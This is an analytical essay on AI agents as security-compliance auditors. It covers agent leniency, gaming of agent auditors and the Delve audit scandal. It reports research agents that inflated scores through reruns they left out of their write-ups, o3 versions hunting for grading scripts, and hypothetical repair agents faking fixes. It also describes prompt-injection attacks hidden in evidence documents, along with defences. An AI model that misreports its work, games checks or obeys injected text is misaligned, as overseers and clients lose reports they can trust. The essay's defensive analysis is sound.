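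Both models nevertheless reported better scores than their methods justified. They repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave random variation more chances to produce a good result. Transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. Owen and Bye are unsure how much of this was intentional cheating and how much was confusion or incoherent behaviour.

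The write-ups misled mainly by leaving things out, which would be hard to spot in an audit report. Suppose an agent tests whether a firewall blocks traffic, gets four failures and one pass, and reports only the pass. The reported result is true, but a reviewer could discover the failures only from a complete log of the tests. The firm should therefore keep a complete log that the agent can't edit.

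### How far this applies to auditors

None of these models was auditing a company, so applying the results to agent auditors is an inference. It is reasonable in some respects, because audit products can run on the same general models, and an agent auditor's report, like a research write-up, goes to someone who may not repeat the work. But an agent reading a recovery plan doesn't get the immediate signal that a coding agent often gets when its code passes. It learns what to treat as success from how its developer scored its practice audits.

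Agents don't always err towards leniency in audit tests. The models in the IT-Grundschutz test were mostly too strict, which is evidence against a general preference for passes. Inaccuracy alone could explain the lenient verdicts in other tests.

An accounting firm could easily test directly whether an agent is lenient towards the client. It could give the agent the same evidence twice, first saying that the auditee is paying and needs the report by Friday, then that an insurer is paying and wants to know what could go wrong. Any consistent difference in the verdicts would be due to the framing, since the evidence is the same.

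Checking whether a model is lenient towards its own writing requires a different test. A compliance platform may use a language model to draft a client's policies, and the auditor's agent may run on the same model. If the model left contractors out of the rule about closing accounts, it may also miss that gap when it checks the rule. A tester could have two models write policies with the same gaps, then have each model audit both sets. If each misses more gaps in its own policies than in the other's, the auditor should use a different model from the platform.

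An agent may also be lenient because of its instructions. Compliance platforms exist to get clients ready for audits, so it is reasonable for a platform to tell its agent to help the client pass. This becomes a problem when an auditor treats that agent's conclusions as independent evidence. Telling the auditor's own agent to be sceptical may help, but agents don't always follow even much more precise instructions. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that research agents ignored explicit rules about how long to spend exploring, how often to seek reviews and how long their papers could be.

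Even if no agent sets out to favour passes, the market may select for agents that report them. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) points out that a customer who gives the next job to the agent that completed the last one is selecting agents in much the same way as training does. In both cases, what an agent did determines whether it is kept, whoever judges it and by whatever standard.

Suppose 100 companies are split equally between two agent auditors. Each year the strict one gives 30% of its clients an unfavourable report, the lenient one gives 5%, and every client with an unfavourable report switches to the other auditor. After three years the strict auditor has about 24 clients, and in the long run about 14. Neither agent has changed, but most companies now have the lenient auditor. If insurers chose the auditor instead, and tracked how often companies made claims after clean reports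 from each one, the strict auditor could gain clients.

### Agents that both repair and check

An agent that repairs faults has the strongest incentive to satisfy a check without meeting its purpose. It can close a finding by fixing the problem, recording an exception, switching off the rule, or changing only the text that the scanner reads. With the SSH rule, it could add the right line to the main configuration file while an included file still allows root login. If the agent's reward depends only on the scanner's result, a false repair gets the same reward as a real one and may be quicker.

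Even the independent scanner in SHIELDS would accept the false SSH repair if it read only the main file, though the agents that review each fix might catch it.

Højmark and colleagues found that versions of o3 often looked for the grading script, in up to a third of runs on some of their tests. A repair agent doesn't need to search for the checks, because CIS and DISA publish them. Reading them is fine, and human administrators do it too. But the agent should not have permission to edit the scanner's rules or approve its own exceptions.

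A vendor that sells both repair and verification also has an incentive to overlook failed repairs, because it would have to report them as failures of its own product. Accounting firms are not normally allowed to audit their own work. An auditor could measure how often repairs pass the scan without working by taking a random sample of repaired findings and testing each one directly, for example by trying to log in as root. If 100 repairs pass the scan and 12 of them fail the direct test, the agent or the scanner has a serious problem. Counting exceptions before and after the repairs would also show whether findings were silenced by adding exceptions.

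### The case for agents as better auditors

Agents may still do better than the people they replace, because human auditors have limited time and work for firms that want to keep their clients. The clearest advantage of agents is that they can check more records. Suppose an auditee has 4,000 records of managers approving access to its systems, and 12 of the approvals broke company policy. An auditor who reads 40 records at random has an 11% chance of seeing any of the 12. An agent that reads all 4,000 and recognises 60% of the bad approvals will find about seven.

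If the agent also wrongly flags 2% of the sound records, someone will have to recheck about 87 records, roughly twice as many as in the human sample, but seven of them will be real problems. Scripts can already read every record that contains only dates and numbers, and agents can also read every record written in prose.

The calculation assumes that the agent's mistakes are scattered. If all 12 bad approvals came from managers who approved their own access, and the agent misunderstands the rule against this, it will probably miss every one. Reading more records won't correct the misunderstanding, so a human auditor should still examine a sample of what the agent passed.

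Agents can also find contradictions between documents that people tend to read separately. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* used leading models to audit tests of AI agents. In one set of scientific tasks, the models found 12 defects that the set's creators later confirmed, although annotators and subject experts had reviewed the tasks several times. In one case, the instructions named one data file and the reference solution read another. In a second set, five models together found 20 of the 24 problems that human experts had identified separately. Auditing 50 tasks cost less than $15.

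This is good evidence that models can notice what reviewers overlook, but the models had all the relevant files, whereas a company being audited may have no document that describes how its staff really close an account. The study also didn't establish how many of the models' other findings were false alarms, and it treats the models' findings as leads for experts to judge.

Some of the defects were in the scoring scripts. One script looked for drug names, although the instructions were to give the drugs' chemical structures in a standard notation. An agent could look for similar mismatches in a compliance check. It might report that the test of access keys measures only their age, then search the company's public code for keys that an engineer has published by accident. The best answer to the complaint that agents can see only what the checks cover is that this limit comes from their task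 and permissions. Most audit firms could relax it, though an agent that can read more of a client's systems is also a bigger security risk.

Developers can also change what they reward. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that safety-related behaviours could become much more or less common during reinforcement learning. A behaviour's initial frequency and its advantage under the reward together helped to predict the change. Across 318 training runs, changes to the reward accurately predicted how far misbehaviour would fall. Leniency might respond in the same way if the developer can tell lenient verdicts from correct ones by using practice audits with known faults.

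Training can't strengthen behaviour that never occurs, a limit that *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* identifies, so the agent also has to look beyond the checklist at least occasionally during training. A developer might have to begin with examples of auditors following a lead from one system to another.

Rewarding an agent for finding faults also gives it a target other than security. If it earned a point per finding, it would score higher by reporting 50 trivial password settings than one remote desktop open to the internet, and higher still by also reporting things that aren't faults. The reward would need to give more weight to serious faults and subtract points for false alarms. Even then, it would favour the types of fault that the developer had thought to include.

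The low cost of agents may help more than any change to their training. If a thorough check costs a few hundred dollars, a hospital could run its own agent on a payroll vendor's evidence, provided the vendor agreed to share it. A false pass would hurt the hospital, and the hospital earns no audit fee from the vendor, so it would have good reason to choose a strict agent.

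## How can an organisation game an agent auditor?

An auditee can fool even a strict agent auditor because it decides which systems the agent sees, prepares them for the audit and supplies much of the evidence. Most of the methods are older than AI and also work on human auditors. With an agent, the auditee can also hide text in its documents that only a model will read, and repeat the audit cheaply until it passes.

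Few documented cases of gaming involve agent auditors. Most of the evidence comes from human audits, regulators' tests, and models that judge research papers or code, so applying it to compliance audits by agents involves some guesswork.

### Choosing a narrow scope

The easiest way for an organisation to pass is to leave its weak systems out of the assessment. The US Department of Defense makes most contractors report a score for how well they protect its information, and in December 2020 Georgia Tech reported 98 for its campus. The Justice Department alleged that the score was fraudulent because Georgia Tech had no campus-wide IT system and the score described a "fictitious" or "virtual" environment. It also alleged that a lab doing cyber-defence research for the military had failed to install, update or run anti-virus tools until December 2021. Bloomberg Government's *Georgia Tech, Justice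 Department Finalize Fraud Settlement* (2025) reported that the case ended in an $875,000 settlement, so these remain allegations.

Georgia Tech reported its own score, but a narrow scope can get past a human auditor too. Management normally chooses the scope, and a small one is legitimate if the report describes it honestly. An agent may be easier to confine than a person because it can inspect only the systems someone has connected it to, while a person visiting the office may notice a server under a desk.

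The best defence is to build the list of systems from records that nobody prepared for the audit, such as cloud bills, domain registrations and the login system, and to ask about any system the scope leaves out. Agents are well suited to this because the work is mostly tedious comparing of lists. A hospital buying a product can do a smaller version by checking that the vendor's system description covers that product.

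### Behaving well only during the audit

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known case of a product that behaved differently under test. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the company installed software that detected an emissions test and turned the full emissions controls on only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States. In January 2017 it agreed to plead guilty to three felony counts and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty.

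The cars passed the official test, so it could not expose the software. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that regulators uncovered the software after independent analysis. The EPA then told manufacturers that it would add tests designed to find such devices. NACS's *EPA Will Road Test All New Vehicles to Check Emissions* (2015) reported that the agency would no longer rely only on laboratory tests.

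A US indictment describes something similar in security audits. According to the GSA Office of Inspector General, prosecutors allege that a manager concealed a cloud platform's deficiencies from outside assessors in 2020 and 2021, and told others to hide its true state during tests and demonstrations. If the allegations are true, the method works on human assessors. Washington Technology's *US charges former Accenture employee with misleading feds on cloud platform’s security* (2025) names Accenture Federal Services as the manager's employer at the time. Six agencies used the platform or planned to, under contracts worth about $250 million, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

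Unannounced checks make an audit harder to game. Suppose a company switches off a safeguard one day in ten, but never on the day of a scheduled audit. Scheduled audits will never catch this, but 12 checks on random days have a 72% chance of catching it (1 − 0.9¹²). An agent can check every day at little cost, and daily checks would almost certainly catch it within a few months.

But an unannounced test in the same laboratory would not have caught Volkswagen, because its software detected when a car was being tested. An agent auditor that always connects from the same account and asks for the same settings is easy to recognise too. A better approach is to look for traces of ordinary work. For the SSH rule, the agent could search months of login records for root logins. An administrator who wanted to hide them would have to falsify the records continually, instead of changing one setting for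 an afternoon.

### Meeting the wording but not the purpose

A company can also follow a rule all year and gain little security from it. For example, it may replace its access keys on time but keep publishing them by accident. A human auditor applying the same rule also has to pass the company, although an experienced one may notice the problem and mention it.

Strategic classification is the study of how people respond when they know the rule that will judge them. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, model it as a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury publishes a rule f that scores each applicant +1 (accept) or −1 (reject). The Contestant starts with features x and may change them to y at a cost c(x, y), so it picks the y that maximises:

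f(y) − c(x, y)

Acceptance instead of rejection is worth 2, so a rejected Contestant will change its features if it can reach acceptance for less than 2.

Their example is school admissions. Children from homes with many books tend to do better at school, but if a school admitted children on that basis, parents could buy books just to get their children in. Suppose admission is worth 2 to a family and each book costs 0.02. A family would then buy almost 100 books, so a school that wants children from homes with more than 150 books should demand 250. It would admit the right children, but many of their parents would have to buy books that nobody reads. A compliance framework that responds to thin policies by demanding longer ones may have much the same effect.

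Keeping the rule secret does not reliably prevent gaming. Hardt and colleagues point out that rules leak, and that outsiders can often work them out from who gets accepted. They also tested a classifier designed to anticipate gaming, using spam from a Brazilian social network and simulated gaming. It did better than a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming.

Hardt and colleagues treat every change as gaming, because their Jury's goal is to judge applicants as they originally were. In an audit, however, a company that encrypts its laptops because a rule requires it is safer. Later work therefore separates improving from faking, and *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) adds the chance of getting caught. In its example, earning a credential lowers an applicant's payoff by 0.6, while inflating a self-reported figure lowers it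 by 0.2. Getting caught lowers it by 2, because the applicant loses acceptance, which is worth 1, and receives a penalty of 1.

| Chance of catching a fake | Expected cost of faking | Cost of improving | Applicant's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3 | 0.6 | Fake |
| 40% | 0.2 + 0.40 × 2 = 1.0 | 0.6 | Improve |

The rule and the costs of improving and faking are the same in both rows. Publishing a rule can therefore lead to real improvement or to faking, depending on how well someone checks, with the tipping point at 20%.

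The consequences of getting caught matter just as much. Suppose an auditee can upload another fake document whenever one is rejected. If the auditor catches a share p of fakes and attempts are independent, the auditee needs 1/(1 − p) attempts on average, at 0.2 each. Faking stays cheaper than improving until the auditor catches two-thirds of the fakes. A compliance platform that lets clients resubmit evidence without limit or record may be creating this situation.

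But checks also produce false accusations, so more checking is not always better. In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's model, the best amount of checking for society is just enough to deter faking. For an audit, a sensible compromise is to publish each requirement and its purpose, then choose at random among several tests of that purpose. An organisation that doesn't know whether the auditor will check the age of its keys, search its public code for keys or review what each key unlocks has more reason to manage its keys properly.

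### Supplying generated or altered documents

An organisation can use a language model to forge convincing records of a year's risk-committee meetings in a few minutes. People can forge evidence without a model, and forged evidence can fool human auditors too, but forging a whole file used to take a lot of work. A compliance platform could also supply false evidence to many clients at once, as critics accuse the start-up Delve of doing.

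The best evidence on how models treat false assurances comes from code review. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave 11 model configurations pairs of functions, one with a security flaw and one with the flaw fixed. Some came with notes that appeared to be from an analysis tool. These included false assurances that a missing safety check was present and false alarms that an existing check was missing. The models could see the code, so they could have checked every note.

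False assurances lowered models' detection rate for real flaws by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy, and sometimes raised it, because the model looked for the check and found it. This is worrying for audits, because an auditee's files consist mostly of assurances. The effect might be larger in audits, since an agent that reads a policy often has nothing to compare it with. However, Liu and Gao cite a study by Thornton in which misleading comments in code had no significant effect on frontier models.

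Telling the model to be careful did not reliably help. The best instruction raised accuracy by 18 points at first, but the gain disappeared on new data. Checking each note against the code in a separate step, then showing the auditing model which claims had failed, worked better. This recovered 12 points of accuracy for one model and half that for a second, though the smaller gain could have been due to chance. An agent auditor could likewise test a claim such as "all accounts are closed within 24 hours" before it judges the control.

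Taking evidence straight from source systems is a stronger defence than asking for documents. But the auditee runs those systems too, so the agent should check that evidence against records someone else keeps. At the payroll company, it could compare account closures with the bank's list of payments. The company can't easily alter that list, which would show when it last paid each employee and contractor.

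Cryptography can show whether someone edited a document after submitting it, but not whether the document was true in the first place. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026), a proposal for governing high-risk AI, assumes that compliance evidence may be designed to deceive. It requires signed audit packages, public logs and hashes, which are digital fingerprints that change when a file does. *AuditWeave* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident log for audit evidence, acknowledges that the log shows what someone recorded, not whether it was true.

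### Hiding text that addresses the model

Language models receive both instructions and evidence as text, and they don't always distinguish between them. Prompt injection exploits this by placing instructions in material that the model is supposed to analyse. For instance, an auditee could add hidden text to a policy, telling the agent to pass every control. This is the only method in this section that works only on models, since a human auditor wouldn't see the text and wouldn't obey it anyway.

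Some researchers have already hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their papers. In *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, Lin (2025) found 18 such manuscripts online. Most of the instructions asked for a positive review or a recommendation to accept. One author defended the practice as a trap for reviewers who break the rules by using AI. Lin is not persuaded, because a real trap could use a neutral instruction, and these all benefited the author. An auditee caught hiding instructions to an agent auditor might offer the same excuse, and Lin's objection would apply there too.

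*On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, describes how in 2026 the organisers of ICML, a major machine-learning conference, hid an instruction in every submitted paper to include two randomly chosen phrases in the review. This caught 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use language models, and the conference rejected 497 papers as a result. In tests beforehand, most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time. Models may be less likely to follow an instruction to change their verdict than a harmless request for two phrases, so an organisation that tried to sway an agent auditor this way could succeed less often.

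The effect of prompt injection on verdicts varies widely between models. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, tested 12 models on 898 conference papers with and without a hidden instruction. Among papers that had scored below 8 out of 10, the instruction raised 71% to at least 8 when Gemini-3-Flash reviewed them, but fewer than 2% when GPT-5.4 did. Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, reports acceptance rates of up to 100% after very simple injections. However, many of the models he tested leaned heavily towards acceptance even without injections, which left little room to raise their acceptance rates.

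More elaborate attacks can succeed more often. In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), an attack that searches for effective wording succeeded up to 73.8% of the time against models used as judges. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) also found model judges vulnerable on many kinds of task. According to the survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), those experiments covered 12 models, and the choice of prompt template alone could shift a judge's robustness by up to 40 percentage points. An accounting firm therefore has to test its product with its own instructions, even if the underlying model did well in someone else's test.

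Digital forensics is a close parallel to auditing because the evidence comes from the person under investigation. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) showed that text planted on a seized device could change a model's conclusion and make it write files to the investigator's computer and contact outside systems. An agent auditor with similar permissions could harm the audit firm as well as reach the wrong verdict, so it should have read-only access and no open connection to the internet.

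Other defences treat every document from the auditee as untrusted data. Breitinger and colleagues cite a technique that marks evidence so that the model can tell it from instructions. It cut the success rate of attacks from over 50% to below 2%, although an attacker who knows the marking scheme can imitate it. Lin suggests comparing the text that software extracts from a file with the text visible on the page, since a mismatch may reveal hidden instructions. These defences don't help against a false statement in the visible text, because it contains no instructions.

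Penalties can also deter prompt injection. ICML treats it as abuse of peer review and may reject all of an offender's papers. An audit firm could similarly end the engagement and tell those relying on the audit why. False accusations should be less of a problem here than with other checks, because a company has no innocent reason to hide instructions to the auditor's agent in its evidence.

### Trying again until an audit passes

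Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of wrongly passing a broken control, and the auditee can run the audit n times and keep the best result. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one wrong pass is:

1 − 0.9ⁿ

| Number of runs | Chance of at least one wrong pass |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 3 | 27% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 88% |

An organisation can shop for a favourable opinion by running an agent auditor repeatedly, and ten runs might take an afternoon. The same tactic works on human auditors, but a human audit takes weeks and hardly any company could afford ten.

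Real reruns are not independent, because a model tends to repeat its verdict on the same evidence. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged each of 774 items eight times and gave the same verdict every time on 91% of them. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested verdicts of "met" or "not met", which are closer to control checks. Over five runs, one judge changed its verdict on about 3% of items, all borderline. Ayyagari's *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that four judges at temperature 0 still changed between 0.13% and 9.7% of their verdicts on reruns.

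Suppose an agent audits 100 broken controls. It always catches 85, always passes six, and passes each of the other nine 44% of the time. It wrongly passes about ten in a typical run, so the error rate is still 10%. After ten runs, nearly all of the nine will have passed at least once, along with the six that always pass. The auditee therefore gets about 15 wrong passes, far fewer than the 65 it would get if every control had an independent 10% chance of passing on each run.

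An organisation can game an agent auditor much more effectively if it revises its evidence between runs. Liu and Gao cite an experiment by Alexopoulos and colleagues in which repeatedly refining the descriptions submitted with code changes hid 32 of 33 real vulnerabilities from automated reviewers. Detailed explanations of each failure help an honest company fix the problem, but a dishonest company can use them to reword its evidence instead.

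An auditee is also more likely to pass if it can combine results from different runs. Suppose it has three broken controls, each with an independent 10% chance of passing on each run. All three have a 0.1% chance of passing in the same run, or about 1% over ten runs. If the auditee can keep each pass and rerun only the failures, its chance over ten runs rises to 28% (0.65³), because each control has a 65% chance of passing at least once. An auditor should therefore retest a failed control only after the auditee has made a real change, and should record both results.

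The main defence is to log every run, including abandoned ones, and to state in the report how many there were. The auditee should not control the log. *AuditWeave* warns that someone who controls the storage could change one record and then rebuild the whole chain, and suggests publishing the chain's latest fingerprint through an outside service.

An auditor can also benefit from reruns by fixing their number in advance and pooling the results. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small models repeatedly choose the better of two closely matched answers. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the model's own majority, and a majority vote needed 11 runs to match the stable verdict 95% of the time. But a majority vote can make a wrong verdict stable. In the example of 100 broken controls, the agent passes the nine uncertain ones slightly less than half the time, so a vote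 would catch only somewhat more than half of them. Sending every control with mixed verdicts to a person would catch almost all nine, though neither method would catch the six that the agent always passes.

Audit logs can't record an auditee's private practice runs. Breitinger and colleagues note that a commercial forensic product ships the same prompts to all its users, so an adversary can study it without access to an investigation. An auditee could likewise buy an audit product similar to the auditor's, rehearse until its documents pass, and submit them once. The official log would contain only the passing run. Fresh evidence, drawn at random after the auditee has submitted its files, offers better protection than logs because the auditee can't rehearse with it.

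### When every auditor runs the same model

Switching auditors would help a weak company less if all the auditors used the same model. A broken control that failed one firm's audit would probably fail the next firm's too, unless the firms gave the model different instructions or evidence. There seems to be no public case of a company switching between agent auditors until one passed it, but an experiment on hiring suggests how this might work. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) simulated up to 20 employers that each used a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants. With 20 employers, about 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3% if the employers had chosen independently.

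The same correlation helps a company that has found a blind spot in an auditing model. Suppose ten of a hospital's vendors have the same flaw in their recovery plans, and any given model has a 10% chance of being blind to it. If the vendors' auditors use ten models with independent blind spots, one vendor will wrongly pass on average. If they all use one model, there is a 90% chance that all ten vendors fail and a 10% chance that all ten pass. The average is the same, but with a shared model the hospital could find that none of its vendors can recover from an attack.

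A shared model also makes gaming more worthwhile. A trick that fools the model behind 50 auditors works on all of them, so it justifies more effort than a trick that fools only one, and consultants could sell it to many clients. But the model's developer could also fix the weakness for every auditor at once, if somebody reports it.

Using several models helps less if they make the same mistakes, and they often do. When two models in one of Kim and colleagues' datasets both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, and more accurate models had more similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting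 providers may overstate how diverse a group of models is.

A standard formula shows what this does to a panel of N auditors whose errors have an average correlation of ρ:

effective number of independent auditors = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured correlations of about 0.68 between agents on the same model and 0.40 between agents on different models. At those correlations, ten agents are worth about 1.4 independent forecasters if they share a model and 2.2 if they use different ones. These figures come from forecasting questions, and the correlation between errors in audits may be higher or lower.

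In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, attacks also transferred between open models 50% to 63% of the time. A second model is still worth having because it would stop some of them. Testing the system directly, for example by trying to log in as root or restoring a backup, should add more, because wording in a document can't change the result.

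## What happened at Delve?

An anonymous author accuses Delve, a San Francisco start-up that sells compliance software, of giving customers draft audit reports that already contained the auditor's conclusions. Leaked drafts support that accusation well, but they are weaker evidence on whether the auditors tested anything before they signed. Delve says independent auditors did the testing. The case offers little evidence about how AI agents behave as auditors, because Delve's critics say its product contained almost no AI.

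### The leak

Delve promised to make companies compliant within days, using AI agents to collect evidence and write reports. Delve lists press coverage of a $32 million funding round in July 2025, and Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* puts the company's valuation at $300 million.

In late December 2025, an anonymous sender emailed hundreds of Delve's customers. The sender warned that a spreadsheet with links to their confidential audit reports had been publicly accessible, and alleged that Delve, not the auditors, was writing the reports. Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, told customers that the allegation was false and their reports were valid. He also confirmed that human error had exposed a document with links to draft audit reports.

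The full accusation came in March 2026 in a post titled *Delve* by DeepDelver (2026), who claimed to work for an affected customer and to have pooled evidence with people at others. McKenzie, in *Delve into compliance theatre*, dates the post to March 18. According to jcmunera, in *Too Sassy for Compliance 2*, Delve replied on March 20 and TechCrunch covered the story the next day.

An anonymous author's stories about their own company are hard to check. The drafts are easier to check because DeepDelver posted them for anyone to download, and in its replies Delve disputes what the files mean but not whether they are real. Kaushik, in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, alleges that an attacker bought Delve's product under false pretences and copied the spreadsheet for a smear campaign. Even if that is true, the drafts are as informative as they would be if they had leaked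 by accident.

### What the drafts had in common

DeepDelver searched 575 text files for distinctive phrases. The files were 494 SOC 2 reports, 259 of them Type II, and 81 ISO 27001 forms.

| Text | Drafts that contained it |
|---|---|
| A sentence about security software with "the feature of scanning the device automatically" | 493 of 494 SOC 2 drafts |
| An ungrammatical sentence about information security policies | 492 of 494 SOC 2 drafts |
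| The same four conclusions that a control "could not be tested" | 259 of 259 Type II drafts |

DeepDelver identifies the one exception as the report for Duos Edge, a subsidiary of a Nasdaq-listed company, which had written its own system description. DeepDelver says the controls and the auditor's conclusions in that report still matched those in all the others.

An auditor may properly write that a control could not be tested if nothing happened to trigger it. According to the drafts, none of the 259 companies had a security incident, a significant change in key staff or a departing customer during the period. The drafts also said that cyber insurance could not be tested because there had been no cyber incidents. That is not a valid reason, because an auditor can test whether a company has insurance by asking to see the policy.

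Some drafts contained the auditor's opinion, the tests and the results before the customers had filled in their part, which consisted of a signature, a short company description, a network diagram and a chart of key roles. Other drafts were for companies with names like "sdfsd", apparently typed at random to try out a script. One had the cover of the audit firm Accorian but the licence number of another firm, Accorp.

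Some of the 494 files seem to be test documents or duplicates, so they represent fewer than 494 customers. Removing the extra files would hardly change the percentages.

### What a shared template can prove

The similarities show that the drafts came from a common template, which Delve doesn't deny. In its *Response to Misleading Claims*, Delve says that many compliance platforms offer a fixed set of controls, that auditors supplied its templates, and that some overlap between reports is therefore expected.

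This is a fair answer for parts of a report. Two payroll companies may have the same rule about closing accounts, and an auditor may test it the same way at both, so the descriptions of the control and the test can match word for word. But the result should depend on what the auditor found at each company, so it shouldn't be written before the auditor has collected any evidence.

The four repeated conclusions are the best evidence that the drafts contained results nobody had found. If each company independently had a 95% chance of keeping all its customers for three months, the chance that all 259 did so would be 0.95²⁵⁹, or less than one in 500,000. Some of the statements that a company had kept all its customers were therefore almost certainly false when Delve's system produced them.

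A draft that gives a favourable result for every control could still lead to an accurate report, if the auditor tested every control and corrected the wrong results before signing. This is a bad way to work, though, because leaving a result alone is easier than changing it.

There is much less evidence about the final reports. DeepDelver compares drafts with finished reports for two companies, Ziina and Cluely, and finds that only a digital signature was added. It asserts that the same is true of the others. For a single company, an unchanged draft could mean that the auditor tested everything and found no problems. That can't be the explanation if hundreds of reports kept the same four conclusions, since some of those companies must have lost a customer or replaced an executive. A researcher could test DeepDelver's claim by checking whether companies that announced a new chief technology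 officer during the audit period have final reports that mention the change.

DeepDelver also describes errors that the use of a template would not explain. The standard Type II report says the auditor inspected confidentiality agreements for a sample of new contractors, but DeepDelver's company had no contractors. The report also says the board has independent members, but the founders were the only directors. This evidence depends on the word of an anonymous author, but if the account is true, it is stronger evidence than repeated wording, because nobody could have carried out those tests and got those results.

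The choice of auditor seems to have made a difference. Prescient Assurance audited Lovable, one of Delve's best-known customers, and DeepDelver accepts that the report's tests and conclusions were specific to Lovable. But the system description still came from Delve's template and included safeguards, such as a VPN, that Prescient had not tested. A competent auditor can therefore run real tests on a platform like Delve's and still sign a report that contains unverified claims.

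None of this shows how secure Delve's customers were. Scape maintains in *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026) that its controls exist and operate independently of Delve, which is quite possible. But if an auditor would have signed the same report for a careless company, the report gives a hospital no reason to prefer Scape.

### Delve's reply

Delve denies faking evidence or signing audit reports, but the two sides agree on more than the tone of their posts suggests:

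| DeepDelver's allegation | Delve's reply | What Delve accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions | Licensed auditors test the controls and issue every final report | Customers received draft reports to edit |
| Delve supplied fake evidence, such as minutes of board meetings | These were templates for customers to review and change | The platform offered pre-written minutes |
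| The audit firms signed whatever they received | The firms were independent and established | Delve later began removing firms that fell short of its standards |
| Only 14 integrations collected data automatically | More than 120 did | Some evidence required manual work |

Delve's main defence is that it never signed a report, but the accusation is that Delve wrote the conclusions and somebody else signed them. Delve also says that customers receive a draft report to edit and that "next" the auditors independently test the controls. If the leaked Type II drafts came from that stage, they contained test results before the auditors had tested the controls.

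Delve softened its position after its first reply. Kaushik apologised to customers for the inconvenience and wrote that the company had grown quickly and fallen short of its own standards. He also announced that Delve was halting any automation that interacts with audit workflows. The halt suggests that the automation had reached further into the audits than a tool for organising a customer's files would need to. It isn't an admission of fraud, though, and a company under this much pressure might also stop a harmless practice.

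Delve also offered every customer a free penetration test and a free re-audit by an independent SOC 2 auditor. The results could settle much of the dispute. If the new auditors designed their own tests and 95 of 100 customers passed without major changes, the original reports would look badly produced but mostly accurate. If half the customers had to build controls that their old reports described as working, those reports were false. But re-audits are optional, and customers with the weakest security have the most reason to decline.

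### How much AI the product contained

Delve advertised agents that would automatically collect evidence from services such as AWS, GitHub and Slack, according to Channel Insider's *Delve Compliance Scandal Exposes AI Vendor Risk Gaps*. DeepDelver describes a product made mostly of forms, in which customers uploaded screenshots of their laptop settings and accepted default answers, including ten ready-made risks and board meeting minutes that needed only names and dates. Kaushik calls this description misleading and points to more than 600 automated tests.

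Many of those tests may well exist, but an automated test needn't involve AI. A script that reads a cloud setting is not an agent, and neither is a program that copies a company's name into a template. According to DeepDelver, no model ever read the evidence and decided that a control had passed, so the case can't show whether agent auditors are lenient.

DeepDelver saw some AI in Pathways, a workflow builder that Delve sold to large companies at a much higher price. DeepDelver's company did not buy Pathways, but it used two other AI tools. One was a chatbot that gave advice on each form, and DeepDelver reports that more than half the time it rated the evidence on the platform as insufficient. If that account is accurate, the chatbot applied a stricter standard than the auditor who signed the report.

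The other was a tool that answered security questionnaires from customers' prospective clients. It filled in about 70% of the answers for DeepDelver's company, partly from the company's policies, which were Delve's defaults. As a result, it stated falsely that the company managed its laptops centrally and regularly practised restoring its backups. The models in the ReCon experiment also had only policies to read, but here a prospective client had asked direct questions and received false answers.

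### Who gained from a pass

In DeepDelver's account, almost everyone benefited when a company passed its audit quickly. Delve first asked DeepDelver's company for $15,000 for SOC 2. When the company threatened to go to a competitor, Delve dropped the price to $6,000 and added ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test. Even if the whole $6,000 had gone to the penetration test, it would have paid only $30 an hour. The company never got the test, and Delve told it that an automated vulnerability scan was enough.

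The audit firms had little money to spend on testing either. DeepDelver reports that a director of Gradient, the firm that handled many of Delve's ISO 27001 audits, offered an ISO 27001 audit and a SOC 2 audit for less than $2,000 in total, with Accorp doing the SOC 2 work. At $100 an hour, this would cover less than 20 hours for both audits, including writing the reports.

DeepDelver estimates that compliance through Delve took about four hours plus two for each employee, or 44 hours for a company of 20, while doing the work properly later took more than 200 hours. The author's company knew that its policies were inaccurate and adopted them anyway. When the questionnaire tool gave false answers to a prospective client, the company kept quiet because it wanted the deal. This customer helped to mislead its own clients, although DeepDelver presents Delve's customers mainly as victims.

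According to DeepDelver, many of the large companies relying on the report never opened it, but some asked for the penetration test results and the latest risk assessment. The company couldn't supply honest versions, and it lost several deals while it tried to catch up. Those clients found the gaps by asking for documents that a real audit should already have examined.

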